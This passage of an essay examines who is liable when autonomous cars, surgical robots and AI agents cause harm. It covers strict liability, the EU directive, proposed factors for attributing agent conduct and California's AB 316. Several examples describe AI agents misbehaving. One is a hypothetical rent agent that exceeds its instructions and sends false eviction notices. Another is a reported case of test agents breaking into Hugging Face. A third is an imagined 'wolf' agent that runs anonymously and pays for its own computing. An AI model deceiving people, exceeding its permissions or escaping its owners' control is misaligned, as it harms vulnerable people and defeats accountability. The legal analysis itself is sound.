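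The objection that victims can't prove which stage failed is therefore strongest when companies divide the work and the victim has to prove fault. It is much weaker under strict liability for the whole product, where the victim only has to show that the car was defective and caused the injury. It is weaker still when insurers or keepers have to pay the victim first, because they have a financial reason to find out who was at fault and more money and expertise to do so than most victims.

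American courts have sometimes helped victims in such cases. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man. California's highest court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. But both hunters had been careless, whereas three of the four companies in the dusk example may have done nothing wrong. It seems harsh to make each company prove that it did not cause the injury, unless the law has made them all answer for the product as a whole.

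A drawback of making one company answer first is that it may pay for a supplier's mistake and then fail to recover the money. To encourage innovation, the EU directive lets a small software firm and the manufacturer that uses its software agree that the manufacturer won't recover the compensation from the firm. The victim can still claim from either. This seems a fair compromise because the manufacturer chose the software and can include the risk in its price.

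### AI agents and their owners

AI agents make it harder to identify a single product or manufacturer. A company might take a model from one developer, connect it to tools from another and give it access to customers' accounts. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Harvard Magazine, 2026), Farrar quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that distribute a task among thousands of subagents. If they caused harm, no human could easily reconstruct how.

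The law professor Daniel Gervais and the AI researcher John Nay argue that courts can assign responsibility for an AI agent's conduct without treating the agent as a legal person. According to Mondaq's summary of their paper, courts already treat companies as having intentions, although companies have no minds, and hold employers liable for what their employees do. They say courts could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people or organisations that built or used it, rather than to the agent itself.

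They propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far the agent went beyond what a human had directed
- whether it persisted towards a goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to earn people's trust
- how difficult it is to explain what it did
- whether people used it in a risky setting or with vulnerable users.

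Suppose a property company tells an AI agent to collect overdue rent, and the agent sends tenants false eviction notices. The agent exceeds its instructions, persists when tenants refuse to pay, and is dealing with people who could lose their homes. A court might treat the deception as intentional and attribute it to the company, as it might if an employee had sent the notices. The company could not avoid liability just by showing that no manager wrote them.

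The proposal helps courts reject the excuse that "the AI did it", but it is less useful for choosing between the developer and the company that used the agent. The first factor also creates a problem, because the further an agent departs from its instructions, the more it seems to act on its own initiative and the less its conduct is connected to any human's decision. In employment law, courts handle this problem by considering whether the employee acted within the scope of the job. They would need a similar test for agents, perhaps based on the permissions that a company gave them.

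California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the share of fault that belongs to others. A tenant suing over a landlord's AI system would no longer have to answer the claim that nobody was responsible, but might still have to show whether the developer or the landlord was.

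Farrar reports that Weinstock and two colleagues propose an approach based on medieval English animal law. Their approach classifies AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, a driverless car is like a pit bull, and an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified is like a fox. Dangerous systems that nobody controls or answers for are like wolves. One advantage is that a victim can start with the owner, who is usually easier to find than the person responsible for a particular fault.

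Farrar describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so they were closer to a dangerous dog that had escaped its known owner. A true wolf would be an agent that someone had copied and released anonymously, and that paid for its own computing. The right to sue its owner would be useless if nobody could find the owner.

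*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake. In the EU, the patient could claim against the manufacturer under the directive if the robot was defective, and might also have a negligence claim against the hospital if it had used the robot for an unsuitable operation. The patient is better placed than a business that loses money because of a software agent, since the directive covers the patient's injury but not the business's loss.

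For financial losses, one option is to make the company that uses an agent compensate the victim first, then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. The company chose the agent's task and permissions, and the victim usually knows who the company is. The rule would also give the company a strong reason to ask for test results before buying and to keep records of what the agent does. But a small shop might have to pay for a fault in a model it had no means of examining, so the rule would probably need compulsory insurance or a limit on what small users owe.

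None of these rules helps someone injured by an autonomous system when there is nobody to hold liable. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company no longer exists, preferably without using public money.
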